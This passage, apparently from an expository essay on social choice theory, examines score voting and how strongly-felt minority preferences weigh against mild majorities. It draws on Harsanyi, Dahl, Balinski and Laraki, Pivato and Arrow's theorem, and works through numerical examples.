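# Score voting and the aggregation of moral preferences: strong minority preferences, impossibility results and bounded scores

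## Scores, utilities and strength of preference

In score voting, each voter rates every option on a fixed numerical scale, say from 0 to 10, and the option with the highest total wins. The method belongs to social choice theory, the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into a single decision. Many writers call it range voting, and *Range voting* (Smith 2000) argues for a version with scores from −1 to +1. People also add or average ratings outside elections. *The Case for Utilitarian Voting* (Hillinger 2005) lists school marks, customer surveys and the polls that ask Americans to place politicians on a "temperature scale" from 0 to 100.

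Scores record how strongly a voter prefers one option to another, whereas a ranking records only which one she prefers. If she gives A 10 and B 9, the one-point gap is the strength of her preference for A over B.

### The rules and a worked example

Approval voting is the simplest case of score voting. Each voter gives each option a score of 1 (approve) or 0 (not approve), and the option with the most approvals wins. According to Hillinger, the electors who chose the doge of Venice between 1268 and 1789 used a similar method, casting a ball for or against each candidate, though a few balls against could amount to a veto.

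Majority rule and the Borda count use only rankings. Under majority rule, one option beats another if more voters rank it higher. The Borda count turns each ranking into points. With three options, a voter's first choice gets 2 points, the second 1 and the last 0, and the option with the highest total wins. Smith treats Borda, approval and score voting as one procedure with different permitted ballots. All three add up the points voters give, but a Borda voter must give the three options 2, 1 and 0 points in some order, an approval voter may give each option only the lowest or highest score, and a score voter may give each option any score on the scale.

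In an example with 100 voters and three options, 70 voters like A best and B almost as much, while the other 30 like B best and think little of A. Nobody wants C.

| | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from each of the 70 voters | 10 | 9 | 0 | |
| Score from each of the 30 voters | 1 | 10 | 0 | |
| Majority rule: first choices | 70 | 30 | 0 | A |
| Borda count: points | 170 | 130 | 0 | A |
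| Score voting: total | 730 | 930 | 0 | B |

Majority rule picks A, which beats B by 70 votes to 30 and C by 100 to 0. Borda also picks A, which gets 170 points from 70 first places and 30 second places, against 130 points for B. Smith points out that when voters are honest, an option's Borda total equals the number of votes it gets across all its two-way contests. For A, that is 70 votes against B plus 100 against C.

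Score voting picks B, by 930 to 730. The 70 voters who prefer A each score it one point above B, which puts A ahead by 70 points among them. The 30 who prefer B each score it nine points above A, which puts B ahead by 270 among them, so B wins by 200 overall. The 30 are a strong minority because they are fewer than half the voters but score A and B further apart than the majority does.

Now suppose the 70 had given B a score of 1 instead of 9. The rankings don't change, so majority rule and Borda give the same figures as before. Under score voting, B's total falls to 370 and A wins easily. A rule that uses only rankings gives the same result whether the majority's preference is weak or strong.

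Approval voting can elect either A or B, depending on where voters set their threshold for approval. If everyone approves of whatever they score above the midpoint of the scale, B wins by 100 approvals to 70. If everyone approves only of their favourite, A wins by 70 to 30.

### Utility from choices between gambles

Adding scores makes sense only if a score such as 9 has a meaning. The most exact meaning available comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. In 1944 they showed how to use a person's choices between gambles to derive utilities, numbers that represent how much the person prefers each option.

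*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) uses fruit to show how choices involving gambles can determine utilities. Someone likes bananas most, coconuts least and strawberries in between. The example gives bananas a utility of 1 and coconuts a utility of 0. The person then chooses between a strawberry for certain and a gamble that yields a banana with probability *p* and a coconut otherwise. They take the gamble when *p* is close to 1 and keep the strawberry when it is close to 0. At some value in between they are indifferent, and that value is the utility of a strawberry. If it is 0.5, strawberries lie halfway between the other two. If it is 0.1, the person finds a 10% chance of a banana as good as a certain strawberry, so strawberries lie near the coconut end.

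Numbers obtained this way also give the right value for gambles. Suppose a strawberry has utility 0.6 and an apple 0.2, and a coin toss decides which one a person gets. The person regards the strawberry as equivalent to a 60 per cent chance of a banana, and the apple as equivalent to a 20 per cent chance. The coin toss is therefore equivalent to half of 60 plus half of 20, or a 40 per cent chance of a banana. Its utility is 0.4, the average of the utilities of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

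The construction works only for people whose preferences meet four conditions. They can compare any two prospects (completeness). If they prefer one prospect to a second and the second to a third, they prefer the first to the third (transitivity). Their preference between two prospects does not reverse when both are mixed with the same chance of a third (independence). No outcome is so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else (continuity). Continuity rules out some moral views. A voter who holds that no benefit justifies even the smallest risk of torture violates it, so no utility number can represent that conviction.

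If the scores in the example are read as utilities, they imply specific choices. Each of the 70 voters would accept B for certain in place of a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of A and a 10 per cent chance of C. Each of the 30 would give up A for any gamble between B and C with more than a 10 per cent chance of B. The economist Harsanyi (2008) shows in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that one gap in a person's utilities is larger than another exactly when the person prefers one even-chance gamble to another. For a member of the majority, the step from C to B (nine units) is larger than the step from B to A (one unit), which means that she would rather have B for certain than toss a coin between A and C.

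Some critics, including Kenneth Arrow and John Rawls, replied that such numbers merely record a taste for gambling, which has no moral weight. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, Harsanyi answers that utilities explain people's attitudes to risk by how much they care about what they could win or lose. Suppose a man pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000. The prize is only 200 times the price, but he must value winning it at least 1,000 times as much as he minds losing the $5, perhaps because he badly needs a car and the prize would cover the deposit. Likewise, someone who risks death escaping a government that barred him from university has given good evidence of how much he wants an education. Harsanyi's reply shows that willingness to take risks can reveal strong desire, but not that it always does. A voter who is merely cautious may make the same choices as one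 who finds B almost as good as A, so we can't always tell them apart by their choices alone.

### One person's numbers and a sum over people

The endpoints in the fruit example did not have to be 0 and 1. We can multiply all of a person's utilities by the same positive number and add the same constant to each, and the new numbers will represent the same preferences over the same gambles. Scores of 10, 9 and 0 become 40, 36 and 0 if we multiply by four, or 15, 14 and 5 if we add five. The zero point and the unit are conventions, but B lies nine-tenths of the way from C to A in every version, and that proportion is a fact about the voter.

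When utilities are summed across people, one of these conventions affects the result. Adding five to one voter's utilities raises every option's total by five and leaves their order unchanged, but multiplying a voter's utilities can change the order. If we multiply the 70 voters' utilities by four and leave the other 30 voters' as they were, A totals 2,830 and B 2,820, so A now wins. No voter's preferences have changed, including their preferences between gambles.

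A sum of utilities therefore needs a common unit but, as Harsanyi observes, not a common zero. Fixing the unit involves an interpersonal comparison, because it implies that one person's gap in utility between two options is larger or smaller than another's. Harsanyi distinguishes this from comparing levels of utility, which means judging who is worse off overall. A rule that gives priority to the worst-off person needs to compare levels.

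The best-known argument for adding utilities also leaves their unit open. Harsanyi proved that if each person's evaluations and the moral evaluation all meet the conditions for utility, and the moral evaluation favours whatever is better for someone and worse for nobody, then moral value is a weighted sum of individual utilities. In Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's version of the proof, this sum is Ann's weight times Ann's utility plus Bob's weight times Bob's utility. Setting the weights equal does not by itself determine how much each person's preferences count, since doubling all of Ann's utilities has the same effect as doubling her weight.

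Whether anyone can compare utilities between people is an old dispute. Arrow, as quoted by Hillinger, held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". Harsanyi starts from the fact that people make such comparisons constantly, for instance when deciding which member of the family most needs the last of the food. They imagine themselves in another's place, with that person's tastes, upbringing and values, and ask how much they would then want each thing. This relies on what he calls the similarity postulate, the assumption that other people's basic reactions are much like our own once we have allowed for such differences. He grants that no observation can verify it. But we rely on the same assumption when we believe that other people have feelings at all, and he finds it illogical to accept it for that belief and reject it for comparisons of utility.

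The argument makes rough comparisons defensible, and a rough comparison may be enough for the example. B keeps the higher total unless a unit of utility for the majority is worth more than about 3.9 units for the minority (270 divided by 70). If the totals were closer, a smaller error in the comparison could change the winner. Harsanyi also concedes that empathy sometimes fails, as when an outsider tries to judge how much pleasure devotees take in a very esoteric form of abstract art.

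### What a score may stand for

We cannot tell from a 9 on a ballot what the voter meant by it. If it is a utility, it represents how the voter would choose between gambles, but the ballot has to supply the unit. Score voting does this by counting a point from one voter as equal to a point from any other. Smith states when that is accurate. Suppose honest voters give their best option the top score, their worst option the bottom score and the rest proportionate scores in between. The winner is then certain to have the highest total utility if the difference in utility between the best and worst options is the same for every voter. If that difference varies between voters, the scores misstate some voters' gaps between options, and putting every voter on the same scale becomes a separate problem.

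A score may instead be a judgement on a shared scale of grades. A teacher who gives an essay 9 out of 10 reports how good it is by a standard that other teachers also use, and her liking for the pupil should not affect the grade. Hillinger prefers the word "judgement" for this reason, and notes that the earliest theorists of voting, including Condorcet, saw an election as a search for the correct answer, such as the best-qualified candidate. Judges must agree on what each grade means, but their grades need not reflect preferences over gambles, and two judges can both give a 9 without either caring who wins. Adding grades still assumes that the step from 8 to 9 is worth as much as the step from 1 to 2, which a shared vocabulary of grades does not guarantee.

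Voters may also choose their scores strategically. Smith defines a rational voter as one who casts the ballot with the best expected result for her, given what the polls suggest about everyone else. If one of the 70 voters expects a close contest between A and B, she may give B a 0 although her honest score is 9. That 0 reflects her expectations as well as her preferences, so nobody can read the strength of her preference directly from it.

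### Moral preferences

People vote based on what would benefit them and what they think is right, and these can conflict. A landlord may prefer no rent control for the sake of his income but still think rent control is more just. His moral preference is his ranking or rating of the outcomes by how right or good he thinks they are.

In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi uses utility to represent what a person wants, which includes more than the person's own happiness. Parents make sacrifices mainly for their children's sake, and people want real achievements, not merely the feeling of having achieved something. Harsanyi counts all these wishes, including the unselfish ones, as personal preferences because they give more weight to one's own family and friends than to strangers. He defines moral preferences as those that give everyone's interests the same weight, and says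 people have them only in the perhaps rare moments when they force an impartial attitude on themselves.

That definition is narrower than the ordinary sense of the term, which is the one used here. On Harsanyi's account, people who agree about what everyone wants, and about how to compare one person's utility with another's, should have the same moral preferences. Any remaining disagreement is about facts and comparisons, and a vote would pool voters' estimates of them. In the ordinary sense, a moral preference may also rest on a duty, a right or a religious command, so voters can agree on all the facts and still rate A and B differently.

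The method of empathy also fits moral preferences less well. It concerns how much satisfaction a person would get from an outcome, but someone who rates A at 1 because she believes it unjust is making no claim about her own satisfaction. Comparing her gap of nine with another voter's gap of one has to rest on something else, perhaps on how serious a wrong each thinks is at stake. A voting rule also cannot check whether a voter has reported a moral preference or a personal one. Hillinger accepts that no one can control whether people vote ethically. The landlord may therefore be asked for his view of justice and score the options by their effect on his rent.

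## When a strongly feeling minority outweighs a mild majority

The 30 voters who prefer B win under score voting because their gap between A and B is nine times the majority's. A smaller group would also have won, and a short calculation shows how small. Suppose a share *p* of the voters score B above A by *m* points each, and everyone else scores A above B by *g* points each. Averaged over all the voters, the minority adds *p* × *m* to B's lead and the majority takes (1 − *p*) × *g* away from it. B therefore beats A when

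*p* × *m* > (1 − *p*) × *g*, which is the same as *p* > *g* / (*g* + *m*).

In the running example, *g* is 1 and *m* is 9, so the threshold is one-tenth of the voters. Ten people with a nine-point gap tie with 90 people with a one-point gap. With 11 against 89, B leads by 99 points to 89.

If voters on the same side have different gaps, *m* and *g* stand for the average gap on each side. Voters who score A and B equally do not affect the comparison. The inequality compares only two options, so B must also beat every other option to win the election.

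On a scale from 0 to 10, a voter can score one option at most 10 points above another. If the majority scores A an average of *g* points above B, a minority that gives B 10 and A 0 must make up more than *g* / (*g* + 10) of the voters for B to win.

| Majority's gap | Share that a minority with a gap of 10 must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 9.1% |
| 3 | 23.1% |
| 5 | 33.3% |
| 10 | 50% |

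Once the majority also uses the full scale, no minority can win, however strongly it feels. Ballots that allow only whole numbers also give large majorities some protection, because the smallest gap a voter can record is one point. A minority of less than one-eleventh therefore always loses if everyone else records a preference the other way. If ballots allow decimals, the majority's gaps can be smaller than one point, so an even smaller minority can win.

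An unbounded scale does not limit how many points one voter can contribute, so a single voter who prefers one option by 100 points outweighs 99 voters who each prefer the other by one point. On a 0-to-10 scale, the same voter contributes at most 10 points and loses to the others' combined 99.

### Dahl's intensity problem

Political theorists call the clash between a strong minority and a mild majority the intensity problem, and they usually cite Robert Dahl's *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956). Dahl uses the term "populistic democracy" for a democracy that aims only at popular sovereignty and political equality. In a passage that Balinski and Laraki (2015) quote in *Majority Measures*, he holds that such a democracy must choose whichever option more people prefer. He later imagines a bare majority that slightly prefers one option and a bare minority that very strongly prefers another.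 He writes that someone who accepts majority rule when both sides feel about equally strongly might find it intolerable in this case, and that "probably no one would advocate the Rule for every situation".

Kendall and Carey quote that remark in *The "Intensity" Problem and Democratic Theory* (1968) and complain that Dahl defends the exception on grounds of political stability and gives no ethical reason for it. They make a similar complaint about Henry Mayo, who discussed the same case in 1960. Mayo asked whether letting a lukewarm 50 per cent plus one overrule a passionate 50 per cent minus one would offend common sense and fair play, and conceded that "in such artificial terms" it would. According to Kendall and Carey, he added only that the situation would not arise, except perhaps where a minority is alienated or permanent.

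Kendall and Carey give the example of two couples deciding how to spend an evening. Three of the four have mild preferences, while Mr Smith is exhausted and cares enormously about staying in to chat. Letting him have his way seems both fairer and less likely to start a quarrel, but these two reasons do not always apply together. The risk of a quarrel depends on what the losers can do about losing. A minority too weak to cause trouble does not threaten stability, so only fairness could justify giving way to it. Kendall and Carey rely on stability and on the cooperation a government needs from its citizens, and they reject the view that strong preferences should prevail "just because they are intense".

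Several writers doubted that any formal rule could solve the problem. In *Intensitet och antecipation*, Anckar writes that majority rule "equalizes unequal intensities" and that there are no proper methods for matching decisions to strength of preference, though democratic processes respond to it to some extent. Dahl expected no solution from constitutional devices such as judicial review or equal representation of the American states in the Senate, according to reading notes on his book at adambrown.info. Score voting is an attempt to solve the problem by letting voters express the strength of their preferences on the ballot.

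### The majority criterion

Because of that attempt, score voting violates the majority criterion, which requires an option to win if more than half the voters like it best. In the running example, 70 of 100 voters like A best, but B wins. Advocates of score voting openly accept this. Their undated page *The "Majority criterion" and Range Voting* gives an example with a much narrower majority and a scale from 0 to 99.

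| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from each of 51 voters | 99 | 50 | 0 |
| Score from each of 49 voters | 0 | 99 | 10 |
| Total | 5,049 | 7,401 | 490 |

Y wins easily, even though X is the favourite of 51 voters. The majority scores X 49 points above Y, while the minority scores Y 99 points above X. With these scores, Y would win whenever the minority made up more than about a third of the voters.

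The advocates regard this result as a merit and support it with an example they credit to Lomax. Three people must share one pizza. Two prefer pepperoni but like mushroom almost as much. The third is Jewish and can't eat pepperoni, and likes mushroom best. The advocates challenge the reader to explain why the majority's first choice should win.

Few people would order the pepperoni, but the strength of the third person's preference is not the only possible reason. He would also be paying for food he cannot eat, which many people would think unfair however mildly he minded. If he could eat pepperoni but adored mushroom, ordering mushroom would seem generous and perhaps still sensible, but the other two would not seem to wrong him by insisting on pepperoni. The original case involves both a large gap in strength of preference and a claim not to be shut out of a shared purchase, and much of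 its force may come from that claim.

Score voting satisfies a weaker version of the majority criterion. The full criterion guarantees victory to any majority with a common favourite, but score voting guarantees it only if that majority also coordinates on exaggerated ballots, giving its favourite 99 and everything else 0. In the example, X would then win by 5,049 to 4,851.

### The argument from equal interests

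The usual case for letting the strong minority win has four premises.

1. An interest of a given size deserves the same weight whoever has it.
2. The gap between a person's scores for two options measures how much the choice between them affects that person's interests.
3. We can compare one person's gaps with another's, at least roughly.
4. When interests conflict, the group should choose the option with the largest total, after subtracting losses from gains.

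B should therefore win exactly when the inequality above holds. If everyone's gap is the same size, the threshold is one half and the larger group should always win. On this argument, majority rule is a good approximation when people feel about equally strongly and a poor one otherwise.

This challenges a common defence of majority rule. Hyland argues in *Voting Systems* that if the majority's option wins, more people are satisfied than not, which comes closer to the ideal of satisfying everyone. But someone who cares about satisfaction needs a reason to count how many people are satisfied and ignore how satisfied each of them is. The philosopher Michael Dummett thought it more reasonable to please everyone collectively as much as possible than to please as many people as possible.

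Balinski and Laraki construct a case in which voters grade two candidates, here called D and E, and the minority's claim does not depend on exactly how far apart any voter grades them.

| Share of voters | Grade for D | Grade for E |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Very Good | Acceptable |
| 30% | Very Good | Poor |
| 36% | Acceptable | Very Good |
| 24% | Poor | Acceptable |

E wins a majority vote by 60 to 40, but D has more grades of Very Good (40 per cent against 36) and fewer of Poor (24 per cent against 30). D has the higher total under any scoring that gives better grades higher numbers. Each of E's supporters prefers E by a single grade, while most of D's supporters prefer D by two. Some other combinations of ballots produce the same overall grades but give D the majority. Balinski and Laraki calculate that majority rule picks E five times in twelve, assuming that all combinations in which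 no voter gives both candidates the same grade are equally likely.

Instead of comparing utilities, Balinski and Laraki assume that "Very Good" means the same from every voter. Their argument also applies only when one option's grades are better throughout. In the running example, A has more 10s than B (70 against 30) but also more 1s, so the argument does not apply, and B's victory depends on how much each step of the scale is worth. Balinski and Laraki favour a rule that uses each candidate's middle grade rather than the total.

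### The argument from equal standing

The opposing argument concerns who is entitled to decide.

1. A collective decision binds people who disagree with it, so a vote is a share of power over others.
2. The members of the group are equals, and each is entitled to the same share of that power.
3. A rule that counts strength gives a voter with a gap of nine points nine times as much power over the choice between A and B as a voter with a gap of one.

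One objection is that a rule that counts strength of preference denies the mild voter her equal share. Nobody proposes giving extra votes to the rich or the learned, the argument continues, and a strong preference seems no better a reason to give them.

A theorem by the mathematician K. O. May appears to support this view. With two options, majority rule is the only rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike, always gives a result, and never counts a gain in support against an option, but lets it break a tie. But May assumed that a voter's opinion consists only of preferring one option or being indifferent. Balinski and Laraki note that he conceded in a footnote that this condition might be unrealistic. Because the theorem excludes strength of preference from the start, it can't show whether strength should count. Balinski and Laraki list parallel conditions for ballots with grades,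 and adding up points satisfies all of them.

Defenders of score voting can also deny that it gives anyone extra power. Every voter has the same range of scores to use, and the 70 could have recorded a larger gap. Someone who abstains from an ordinary vote has no effect on the result, but we still regard her as an equal.

The comparison with abstention is only partly convincing. A person who abstains deliberately leaves the decision to others, but the 70 who gave B a 9 were rating how good B was and may not have meant to let the minority decide. Whether score voting respects their equal standing depends on whether they understood each score as a share of power to use or as an honest rating.

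The two arguments can both be right. B may be the better outcome while the majority is entitled to choose A, just as the two pepperoni eaters may be entitled to outvote their friend and still act badly if they do. The argument from interests is then advice to the majority about how to vote. To use it to defend a voting rule, one has to show that the better outcome matters more than the majority's entitlement.

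### Four test cases

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick attacked the adding of utilities by imagining a "utility monster" that gains far more from any sacrifice people make for it than they lose. If 99 people each lose 10 units of utility and the monster gains 1,000, the total rises, so the argument from interests requires the sacrifice. One reply is that no such monster exists and that our reaction to it is a poor guide, since we can't really imagine a life that goes so much better than ours. This weakens the example, but the principle would still favour anyone who got unusually large benefits from resources.

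A 0-to-10 scale prevents the monster from outweighing 99 people unless each of them loses less than about 0.1 points. But it does this by recording the monster's interest as smaller than it is, which violates the premise that interests of equal size get equal weight. Anyone who defends score voting by pointing to its limited scale has therefore accepted part of the case for equal standing. The scale also limits only each voter's score, not the combined weight of a large group. If 40 voters prefer one option by 10 points and 60 prefer the other by six, the 40 win by 400 to 360.

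The case for counting strength of preference is strongest when a minority is defending its basic interests. Suppose A is a small tax cut and B keeps open the only clinic that treats a disease 30 of the voters have. Majority rule closes the clinic and score voting keeps it open. But if only five voters have the disease and their gap is still nine points, they lose by 95 to 45. Their need for treatment has not changed, so a rule that protects them only when they are numerous seems to protect them for the wrong reason. A minority that has long gone without may also have learned to expect little, and so score the options closer together than its needs justify.

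Many opponents of counting the strength of preferences prefer legal rights because they protect small groups as well as large ones. Rights have drawbacks too. Nitzan and Nitzan note in *Balancing Democracy* that requiring more than a simple majority usually favours the status quo, while constitutional safeguards favour the minority. Rights also cannot settle every ordinary conflict in which one side may have far more at stake, such as which street gets a bus route. Counting strength is more plausible for these decisions than as a replacement for rights.

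Now suppose that the strong minority wants to harm someone. Thirty zealots want to close a small sect's temple and score closure nine points above leaving it open. The sect's five members each score leaving it open 10 points above closure, and the remaining 65 voters oppose closure by one point. The zealots win by 270 points to 115, although 70 of the 100 voters are against them. The worshippers' losses count as well, so a sect of 23 would have saved its temple by 277 to 270, but smaller groups have no such protection from other people's hostility.

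Harsanyi's answer was to exclude malice, envy, sadism and other antisocial preferences from the sum. He could still treat everyone's interests equally because he denied that a wish to hurt someone creates an interest worth serving. A voting rule cannot easily exclude these preferences, because ballots don't record motives and the zealots may sincerely believe they are saving souls. Majority rule has a related weakness, since 51 zealots could close the temple however much the worshippers suffered. Counting strength of preference lets fewer zealots close it when most other people barely care.

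In the last case, a fanatic who wants to harm nobody scores A at 1 because she regards it as an abomination, while other voters have considered the matter carefully and think A slightly better than B. Her interests are no more at stake than theirs, so giving her conviction nine times the weight of theirs requires some other justification.

### What the strength of a moral conviction shows

A strong moral preference might be evidence that the voter is right. On questions with a correct answer, more reliable voters deserve more weight. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and voters judge independently. The vote of someone who is right nine times in ten multiplies the odds of her answer by 9 (0.9 divided by 0.1), while the vote of someone who is right six times in ten multiplies them by 1.5. Five of these less reliable voters who disagree with her multiply the odds of the other answer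 by about 7.6, so her vote should outweigh theirs, but six multiply them by about 11.4 and should prevail.

These weights depend on how often people are right, not on how certain they feel. Confidence is useful when people who are right tend to be more confident, but for moral questions we usually have no agreed record of who was right. The fanatic would feel just as certain if she were mistaken. If we know nothing about who is more reliable, the argument from correct answers favours majority rule. Balinski and Laraki, who otherwise criticise that rule, accept it for a jury deciding between guilty and not guilty. They cite Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that if each juror is independently more likely than not to be right, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows.

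A large gap between a voter's scores may instead express her judgement that one option is gravely wrong. That judgement deserves attention, since a voter who thinks a policy amounts to killing may have noticed something that a voter who sees only a minor inconvenience has missed. But it should influence others through the reasons for it. Adding her score to the total gives her judgement influence whether or not anyone finds those reasons convincing, and would do so even if she were gravely mistaken.

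The strength of a preference may also show how much losing would harm the voter. If the law forces someone to take part in what she considers murder, she bears a serious burden even if she is wrong that it is murder. Avoiding that burden is one of her interests, so it can count in the argument from equal interests. But an exemption would often relieve the burden without giving her the outcome she wants. For example, a doctor who objects to a procedure can be free to refuse to perform it while other doctors still do.

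Counting moral preferences may also give some interests double weight. Suppose 10 people need a wheelchair ramp and another 20, who would never use it, strongly support it out of sympathy. Adding all 30 score gaps counts the users' interest once through their own scores and again through their supporters'. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised this objection to utilitarian arguments that count people's preferences about what others should have. A defender can answer that the 20 are reporting a judgement about justice, and that citizens are entitled to vote on justice. That justifies giving each of them a vote, but giving extra weight to a large gap still has to be justified by one of the other considerations, such as reliability or the harm of losing.

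### Measuring the two kinds of violation

Nitzan and Nitzan try to compare the damage done by overruling majorities with the damage done by disregarding strength of preference. They measure strength of preference by Borda count points and look at pairs of options that majority rule and the Borda count rank differently. They define the damage from following the majority as the minority option's lead in points divided by its total points, and the damage from following the Borda count as the majority's lead in voters divided by the size of the majority.

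In their example, three voters rank four options, and Borda gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 points from first place to last. Two voters prefer *w* to *x*, but *x* has three points and *w* has two because the third voter puts *x* first and *w* last. Choosing *w*, as the majority prefers, gives up (3 − 2) / 3, or one-third, of the higher Borda score. Choosing *x*, as Borda recommends, gives up (2 − 1) / 2, or one-half, of the larger vote count. Majority rule is therefore the better choice for this pair.

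They then compare the average costs over many randomly generated electorates. Majority rule does better than Borda. With three options and 51 voters, it has the lower cost in about 59 per cent of the pairs on which the two rules disagree, and with ten options and 10,001 voters, in about 68 per cent. But the difference in average cost is only about 0.001 with three options and 10,001 voters. In a separate comparison, the plurality rule, which counts only first choices, does better than majority rule. They suggest this is because a rule that records less about voters' preferences departs less from the principle it violates.

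We learn little from these results about strong minorities like the one in the running example. Borda and majority rule both choose A there, so both costs are zero even though the minority's gap is nine times the majority's. The first cost also depends on an arbitrary zero point. If Borda gave 4, 3, 2 and 1 points instead, every ranking of the options would stay the same, but in the illustration the cost of following the majority would fall from one-third to one-sixth, and the average comparison might change too. The second cost does not depend on an arbitrary zero point. It is about 4 per cent when a rule overrules 51 voters in favour of 49, and about 89 per cent when it overrules 90 in favour of 10, so it at least reflects that the second decision is much harder to justify to the losers.

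### When majority rule and the utilitarian total agree

How often the dispute matters depends on how strength of preference is distributed. *Condorcet Meets Bentham* (Pivato, 2014) gives an exact condition for majority rule and total utility to agree. Option A has higher total utility than option B if the mean of voters' utility differences (A minus B) is positive, and a majority prefers A if the median is positive. When the mean and median have the same sign for every pair of options, one option beats every other in a majority vote and also has the highest total utility.

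In the running example, the differences for A against B are +1 for 70 voters and −9 for 30. The median is +1 and the mean is −2, so the two rules disagree. Pivato shows that they must agree whenever the mean, ignoring its sign, is larger than the standard deviation of the differences. For A against C, the mean is 7.3 and the standard deviation is about 4.1, so the rules must agree. For A against B, the standard deviation is about 4.6, which is larger than 2, so agreement is not guaranteed.

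Pivato then assumes that each voter's utilities are independent random draws from the same probability distribution. If the mean and median of the difference in utility between every two options have the same sign, the probability of agreement approaches 1 as the electorate grows. A normal distribution (a bell curve) meets this condition because its mean and median are equal, provided no two options have the same average utility. With seven options, 10,000 voters and illustrative values for two constants that depend on the distribution, the probability is at least 97.5 per cent. He proves similar results for voters who prefer policies closer to their own ideal, provided the voters' ideals follow certain symmetric patterns.

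A larger electorate does not remove the conflict if the distribution of preferences contains a strongly feeling minority. Suppose each voter has a 70 per cent chance of feeling like the majority in the example and a 30 per cent chance of feeling like the minority. As the number of voters grows, the shares settle near 70 and 30 per cent, and it becomes almost certain that the majority will prefer A while B has the higher total.

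The earlier paper *Statistical utilitarianism* (Pivato, 2013) examines whether a large electorate can make up for poor information about utilities. Errors in reported utilities and in the comparison of one person's units with another's tend to cancel out if they are independent and average zero. In one illustration with 600,000 voters, there is a 99 per cent chance that the average utility of the option with the highest observed total is within 1.1 per cent of the utility range from the best possible average.

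Even the Borda count, which uses only rankings, can then come close to the highest total. With three options, Pivato proves this for utilities drawn from any symmetric distribution with finite variance, as long as people with one ranking don't systematically feel more strongly than people with another. The running example breaks that last condition because the gap between the top two options is nine times as large for voters who rank B first as for voters who rank A first. Borda chooses A with 100 voters and would still choose it with 100 million in the same proportions.

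## What Arrow's theorem leaves open to rules that use scores

Majority rule and the Borda count use only rankings, and in 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule of this kind can meet a short list of modest conditions. Score voting uses more than rankings, so its defenders can reply that the theorem doesn't apply to it, though whether that reply succeeds depends on what the scores mean.

### Arrow's theorem

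The theorem concerns a group of two or more people and at least three options. No rule for turning the members' rankings into a collective ranking satisfies all of these conditions:

1. The rule works for any combination of rankings (universal domain).
2. The collective ranking is complete and transitive.
3. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too (weak Pareto).
4. No one person's preferences prevail whatever the others want (non-dictatorship).
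5. The collective ranking of the options in a menu, meaning the options available in a given decision, depends only on people's preferences over those options (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, point out that Arrow also assumed, without listing it as a condition, that the group has a single ranking of all possible options and applies it to every menu. Removing one option therefore never changes how the others compare. They call this menu independence. Combined with the fifth condition, it means the group's ranking of A and B can depend only on who prefers A and who prefers B.

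Majority rule satisfies that restriction but can fail to produce a transitive ranking. If one voter ranks three options X, Y, Z, another Y, Z, X and another Z, X, Y, then majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. The Borda count always produces a ranking but violates the restriction. Suppose the running example has a fourth option, D, and the 70 voters rank the options A, B, C, D. If the other 30 rank them B, A, C, D, then A beats B by 270 points to 230. If the 30 rank them B, C, D, A, then B beats A by 230 to 210, although every voter ranks A and B in the same order as before.

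A two-person case shows where the conflict comes from, if we strengthen Arrow's conditions slightly and require the rule to treat people alike and options alike. Ann ranks the options X, Y, Z and Bob ranks them Z, X, Y. They disagree about X and Z, so if only their rankings of those two options against each other may count, X and Z must tie. Y and Z must tie for the same reason. By transitivity, X and Y then tie. But Ann and Bob both prefer X to Y, so the group should too.

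Scores remove the contradiction because the two disagreements no longer have to be equal. Suppose Ann scores X, Y and Z at 10, 5 and 0, while Bob scores them at 5, 0 and 10. Ann's gap between X and Z is twice Bob's, so X beats Z by 15 to 10. Bob's gap between Z and Y is twice Ann's, so Z beats Y by 10 to 5. The collective ranking is X, Z, Y, which respects their shared preference for X over Y.

### Scores with a shared meaning

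Score voting satisfies all of Arrow's conditions once we restate them for scores. Voters may give any scores on the scale, the totals always produce a complete ranking, an option that everyone scores higher gets a higher total, and nobody is a dictator. The ranking of two options depends only on the scores voters give those two. If we remove C from the running example and the voters keep their scores, B still wins by 930 to 730.

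The restated independence condition is weaker than Arrow's. When the 70 voters lower B from 9 to 1, A overtakes B even though every voter's ranking stays the same. Arrow's version forbids this, but the restated version permits it because some scores for B have changed. The restatement is reasonable only if the meaning of a 9 doesn't depend on the other options on the ballot.

Zhao (2021), in *An Axiomatization of Range Voting with Qualitative Judgement*, gives the numbers such a meaning. On a scale from 0 to 1, a 1 stands for the best option the voter could imagine, a 0 for the worst and 0.5 for a neutral attitude, and all the voters must accept these definitions. Zhao then proves that averaging the scores is the only rule that satisfies five conditions:

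- It treats voters alike.
- If every voter gives an option the same score, that is the option's collective score.
- Raising or lowering every score by the same amount leaves the order of the options unchanged.
- If part of the electorate raises its collective score for an option, the whole electorate's score for it rises.
- Two groups of equal size whose collective scores lie equally far above and below 0.5 cancel out and produce 0.5.

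The proof for two voters shows how these conditions lead to an average. Suppose the voters give option J scores of 0.2 and 0.6, and both give option K a score of 0.4. If all four scores rise by 0.1, J has 0.3 and 0.7, which cancel out to 0.5, and K has 0.5 from both voters. The options now tie, so they must also have tied before the increase, when K's collective score was 0.4. J's original collective score was therefore also 0.4, the average of 0.2 and 0.6.

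Much of the theorem's result depends on the cancelling condition, which makes an interpersonal comparison by treating one voter's 0.7 as exactly as far above neutral as another's 0.3 is below it. Zhao openly assumes that scores are comparable in this way, so the theorem establishes how to combine comparable scores but doesn't show that anyone's scores are comparable. Arrow thought such comparisons meaningless. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the economist Amartya Sen argued that a planner may be justified in using them. Lehtinen's *A welfarist critique of social choice theory* defends their use in judging voting rules.

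### Utilities that nobody can compare

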